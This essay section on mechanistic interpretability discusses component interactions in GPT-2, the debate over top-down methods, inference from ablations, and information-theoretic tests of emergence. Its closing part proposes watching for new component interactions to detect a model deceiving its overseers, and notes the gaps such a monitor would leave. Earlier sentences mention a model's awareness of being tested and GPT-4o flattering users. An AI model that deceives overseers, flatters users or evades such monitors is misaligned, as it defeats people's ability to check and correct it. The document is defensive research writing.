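Researchers can also look for better parts in the weights. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) used singular value decomposition to split each matrix in the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small into a sum of simple maps. Each map reads the input along one direction and writes along another. Within a matrix, the input directions are all at right angles to each other, as are the output directions. Ahmad and colleagues then learned which maps to keep so that the model's predictions changed as little as possible.

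Discarding about 91% of the directions lowered accuracy on the IOI task from 0.79 to 0.70. Name mover head 9.6 contains several directions with different roles. One separates names from actions, another responds to names, often more strongly to their first mention, and a third responds to the first token of the text. Ablating the whole head removes all of these, so an interaction between 9.6 and another head may involve only one of its directions.

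Ahmad, Joshi and Modi did not measure interactions between directions, and they acknowledge that treating each matrix separately may hide effects that depend on several components. Unlike an autoencoder's dictionary, their decomposition has the advantage of being essentially unique for a given matrix. But orthogonal directions do not necessarily have independent effects, because directions that feed the same softmax can interact just as two heads can.

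### What a better choice of parts leaves

Better components can remove interactions that arise because one feature is split across many neurons, or because no component represents a product the network computes, but the nonlinear steps that come later remain. When Kamath and colleagues wrote attention scores in terms of features, each score was still a sum over pairs of features, so the features interacted by construction.

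A coarser part can also hide an important interaction. In the IOI circuit, the name movers and their backups both push the residual stream towards "Mary". A feature for "the next word is Mary", read after the last of these heads, would combine their contributions, and ablating it would remove them all together. The redundancy between the heads would no longer appear in the list of effects. To find out what happens when the name movers fail, a researcher would still have to ablate the heads.

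## Whether interactions defeat component-wise explanation

Better components reduce interactions but do not remove them, and some critics conclude that explaining a network part by part cannot work. That conclusion could rest on any of three claims, which people often run together:

- A list of single-component scores can mispredict what the network does.
- A description of the components and their connections can mispredict it.
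- The network as a whole has properties that no account of its components could yield.

### Scores, circuits and wholes

The OR gate proves the claim about scores. Its two inputs both score zero, and so do two parts that do nothing. But ablating both inputs changes the gate's output, while ablating both idle parts does not, so no rule that uses only the scores can correctly predict the joint effect for both pairs.

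A list of scores is not much of a mechanistic explanation, though. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) uses the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition of a mechanism, as something that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation. The scores leave out the operations and the organisation. The formula for an OR neuron, 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), includes both and correctly predicts the result of every ablation.

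A complete description of a network's parts and connections, including its weights, determines the output for any input and any ablation, apart from rounding and deliberate randomness. It also determines the interactions, because it includes the attention scores, neurons and normalization that produce them. However, this description is the network itself, which for GPT-2 small means more than 100 million numbers, and a person can run it without understanding it.

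Any description short enough to understand leaves something out, and whether the omissions matter depends on how many small terms are left out. Suppose ablating any one of 20 heads alone does 0.1 damage, and each pair of heads has an interaction that adds 0.02 when both are ablated. The single-head damages add up to 2.0, but the 190 pairwise terms add up to 3.8. Ignoring the interactions because each is only a fifth the size of a single head's effect would miss nearly two thirds of the joint damage. If only five of the pairs interacted, ignoring them would miss just 0.1 out of 2.1.

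The claim about circuit descriptions is false in principle but may hold in practice, and the measurements are mixed. In the late layers that Ma and colleagues tested, adding up the effects of single features explained at least 92% of the variance. For 16 steering directions in one model, adding up their individual effects explained about 36%.

An interaction is a difference between results, and the network's parts and their connections determine those results. Interactions therefore do not support the claim that the whole network has properties that no account of its parts could explain. Anyone who defends that claim would have to name such a property and show that it could not be worked out even from complete knowledge of the network's weights, inputs and activations.

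Whether an answer is true can't be derived from the network's parts alone, because truth also depends on facts outside the network. This shows only that some explanations need those facts. If a network's behaviour were so intricate that nobody could predict it faster than by running the network, that would seriously limit prediction, but the behaviour could still be derived from the parts, because running the network is one way to derive it.

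### The case for studying networks from the top down

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a guest commentary for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that mechanistic interpretability is wrong to start from a network's components. They describe neural networks as complex systems, with countless weak nonlinear connections among huge numbers of components. Scientists usually study such systems through their higher-level properties. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contributions of neurons.

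They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind can't fully capture what an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, a far smaller model could presumably do the same things. A summary could still capture the main patterns, but it would lose the unusual cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and risks often arise.

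Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that a model's reasoning has to consist of steps a person could follow. Drivers often can't say why they chose one parking spot over another, because too many small factors went into the choice.

Finally, they point to the field's record:

- Saliency maps are meant to show which parts of an input matter to a decision, but a 2020 paper found that one such method gave almost the same maps after layers of the model had random values.
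- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, until researchers tried another dataset and the pattern vanished.
- Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the components behind one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

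As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which involves finding patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthening or suppressing them. They report using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. In support, they note that models often keep most of their behaviour when whole layers are missing, and infer that how components are organised matters more than the components in isolation.

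The argument about length is a good argument against expecting a short, complete explanation of a large model, but it has less force against explanations of single behaviours. The IOI circuit fits in a small table, and this does not imply that its 26 heads could replace GPT-2 small, which does much else. However, the circuit and the whole model behaved differently under some ablations, which is the kind of failure in unusual cases that the commentary predicts.

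The evidence from removing layers is weaker. Redundancy and self-repair would both let a model survive the loss of a layer, and researchers can measure both by ablating components jointly. The definition of a mechanism would also lead one to expect that organisation matters more than isolated parts.

Higher-level explanations still use components. Weather models, for example, divide the atmosphere into cells, which are coarser parts, and calculate how neighbouring cells affect one another. A direction in activation space is also a component, because a researcher can add or remove it separately. The steering directions that Ma and colleagues combined were far less additive than features at a single layer, so top-down methods have to account for interactions too.

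### Replies from mechanistic researchers

Several researchers have answered sceptics of this kind, though mostly without naming Hendrycks and Hiscott. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists are still trying to understand.

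Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* adds that researchers can observe every part of a model and repeat any experiment as often as their computers allow. Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is right about access. This access lets researchers measure any particular interaction, though it does not reduce the number of possible combinations. Goodfire also concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers will eventually be able to explain.

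Potts makes a larger concession about safety, where he thinks gains have come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed it from the model's outputs, and as far as the public knows, no one identified a circuit responsible. He would rely on behavioural testing in the near term while investing in interpretability for the long term.

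Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defends the Explanatory View Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks contain implicit explanations and that researchers can extract and understand them. A well-tested circuit supports the hypothesis for one behaviour, but many more circuits would be needed to support it for a whole model.

Another response is to build networks that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers with most weights at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned each model to the part responsible for a given task.

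*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, compares the results with the IOI circuit, which has 26 heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The sparse models' circuits also pass a somewhat harder test, in which every component outside the circuit is set to its average over all the training text instead of over prompts for the same task.

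This is encouraging evidence that networks with few connections can have simple mechanisms, but it does not show that existing models do, because the researchers trained these networks specially. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the work "a very ambitious bet". *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* says that every current interpretability technique scores zero on the strictest available tests, and that full understanding may be impossible.

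A commenter on the post objects that, to be sure of the answer to even one question about a model, a researcher must rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that would change the answer. This objection is close to the problem of interactions. The commenter had hoped that good but imperfect arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic, partly because of self-repair and negative heads.

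Google DeepMind's team has given up the more ambitious goal of reverse-engineering whole models and now works on problems where it can measure progress, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites work at Anthropic on a model's awareness that it was being tested, in which simple steering of activations worked better than complex methods.

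Summarizing his interview with Nanda, Wiblin suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still be useful if other techniques filled the gaps. This is reasonable for many purposes, but the missed concepts could include those behind the rare failures that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

The opening post of *SAE vs. RepE*, a forum thread about the commentary, suggests that the two approaches may compete for funding but need not compete otherwise. A top-down method can find a direction that controls a behaviour, and researchers can then use mechanistic methods to identify which components write to it and which read from it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) similarly proposes combining mechanistic work with the theory of training, which could explain why particular mechanisms form.

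### What an intervention on parts allows one to conclude

Both sides need to know how much an experiment on components can establish. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates several conclusions that are easy to confuse. The network may not use information that can be read from a component's activity. If ablating the component changes the behaviour, the component is causally relevant, but its function is still unknown.

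In a study of zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region immediately stopped the birds from singing, but they recovered their song after permanent damage to the same region. Suddenly silencing the region also disturbs downstream circuits, so the immediate effect is a poor guide to what the region itself contributes. Similarly, the effect of ablating an attention head in a language model depends on how later components respond.

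Hu and colleagues recommend establishing a component's role by stating in advance what operation it performs, then predicting which later quantities will change and which will stay the same. For an S-inhibition head in the IOI circuit, the prediction would include a change in where the name mover heads attend, not just a lower logit difference.

To establish how the roles of several components fit together, researchers have to intervene on those components jointly. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. While the mice waited, activity in a motor area on both sides of the brain predicted the movement. The two sides might have maintained this activity separately, redundantly, or by depending on each other.

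Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, and its activity recovered soon afterwards. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. They concluded that the two sides are partly redundant and that the intact side can restore the other. This resembles comparing D(A) and D(B) with D(A,B), but they also recorded the activity over time. They could have inferred the redundancy from the final movement alone, but not the restoration.

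Hu and colleagues also treat the choice of component as a hypothesis to test. In some studies, different components carried out the same algorithm at different stages of training or in models of different sizes. In such cases, a description of the algorithm is more stable than a description of the components, which supports part of the case for working from the top down.

### Three tests of emergence

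Claims about wholes and parts often use the word "emergence" without a test for it. Riedl and Rosas, in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose accepting a claim of emergence only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. They give three tests, which measure how well a system's present state predicts its state a chosen number of steps (ℓ) later.

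The test of emergence capacity takes two parts, i and j, and asks whether their present states carry synergy about their joint future state:

Syn(X_i(t), X_j(t); future state of both) > 0

Researchers usually calculate this for every pair and take the median. The test does not require defining the "whole", but it can detect only synergy within pairs.

The other two tests begin with a macro-variable V, a single quantity calculated from all the parts, such as their average. The unique-information test asks whether V predicts something about the future of the parts that no individual part predicts:

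Un(V(t); X(t+ℓ) | X(t)) > 0

Here X(t) means the parts considered individually. If it meant all of them together, the result would always be zero, because together they determine V. Riedl and Rosas consider this the most rigorous test, but it requires the full statistics of how the parts change, which are rarely available for a large network.

The practical test replaces that requirement with a subtraction:

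Ψ = I(V(t); V(t+ℓ)) − Σ I(X_k(t); V(t+ℓ)), summed over all parts k

If Ψ is positive, V provides more information about its own future than the sum of what the parts provide individually. This test can detect synergy among any number of parts, but it subtracts redundant information once for every part that carries it.

For example, suppose three heads are each randomly on or off at every step, except that the parity of the number that are on (odd or even) never changes. The current state of any two heads doesn't help predict their next state, so the test of pairs finds nothing. If V is the parity, its current value fully predicts its next value, but no single head helps predict it, so Ψ is 1 bit. If V is instead the state of one head, Ψ is zero.

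If we add heads that each hold a copy of a second unchanging bit, and include that bit in V, V has 2 bits of information about its own future, and each copy supplies 1 of them. Ψ is 2 − 1 = 1 with one copy, 0 with two, and −2 with four. The synergy among the original three heads is the same in every case, so a negative Ψ is inconclusive.

A positive result can also mislead if V depends partly on something outside the listed parts, such as a hidden target that stays the same throughout. V could then predict itself even if the parts carried no information about it. Riedl and Rosas warn in their reporting guidelines that a positive Ψ reflects the macro-variable, not synergy, when the sum over parts is close to zero. But in the example with three heads, that sum is zero and the synergy is real, so the warning is best read as a reason to check what V depends on.

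The verdict can also depend on the measure of synergy. An AND gate with independent, fair inputs had 0.5 bits of synergy under one rule for redundancy and 0.189 under another. In their worked example, Riedl and Rosas use a third measure, which is how much one can reveal about the output without revealing anything about either input on its own. One can reveal whether the inputs differ. If they do, the output must be 0, and if they match, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. This reduces the average uncertainty about the output from 0.811 bits to 0.5, so the synergy is 0.311 bits.

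All three measures give some synergy for the AND gate, but in other cases they differ on whether there is any. If two unconnected heads each repeat their own random bit at every step, the minimum rule gives 1 bit of synergy, so the pair passes the test of emergence capacity. The rule that Harder and colleagues proposed gives zero.

Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that their theory does not specify which parts, target, number of steps or measure to use. They advise researchers to justify these choices, try alternatives, and compare the result with a suitable baseline. This comparison should catch the example of the unconnected heads, provided the baseline keeps each head's own pattern over time. Because the theory leaves these choices open, a positive result is evidence of emergence relative to the choices made.

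Passing these tests reveals a limit on studying parts one at a time, but it does not show that the whole has properties beyond any account of its parts. The output of an XOR with independent, fair inputs is entirely synergistic, yet two neurons can compute it and a one-line formula explains it. Riedl and Rosas, whose criterion makes claims of emergence easier to dispute, warn that joint behaviour does not imply a joint mechanism, and recommend ablation or other interventions for claims about mechanisms.

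The "emergent abilities" that appear as models grow are a separate issue, because researchers identify them by comparing models of different sizes. Some may be artefacts of how performance is scored.

### New interactions as a warning of unusual behaviour

Researchers cannot check a model on every situation it will encounter, so they would like a warning when it starts to work in a way they have not examined. MacLeod and colleagues suggest looking for new interactions. Researchers would first measure the separate and joint effects of components on inputs where people have supervised the model thoroughly. Somewhat larger or smaller single effects in later use might be harmless, but an interaction between components that had previously worked independently would suggest that the model was working in a new way.

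With invented numbers, two heads might have these damages:

| | D(A) | D(B) | D(A,B) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised inputs | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| New input | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.5 | +0.8 |

The single scores are the same on both rows, so a monitor that tracked only those would miss the change.

MacLeod and colleagues are particularly concerned about a model that deceives the people overseeing it. They expect this deception might appear as a surprising interaction between components that reason about the outcomes people will check. They describe looking for such interactions as a potentially promising future direction, but report no experiment that tests it.

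False alarms would be a problem, because ordinary prompts could produce interactions that were never seen under supervision. For example, when two heads both draw a later head's attention to the same position, their interaction can change from +0.41 to −0.41 just because a competing position has a higher score. A convincing test would use a model with a known hidden behaviour and compare how often new interactions flag that behaviour with how often they flag inputs that are merely unfamiliar.

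Another difficulty is that checking every pair of heads on each new input would take thousands of joint ablations, even in GPT-2 small. A practical monitor would have to follow a small set of pairs chosen in advance, and could miss a new interaction between any other pair.
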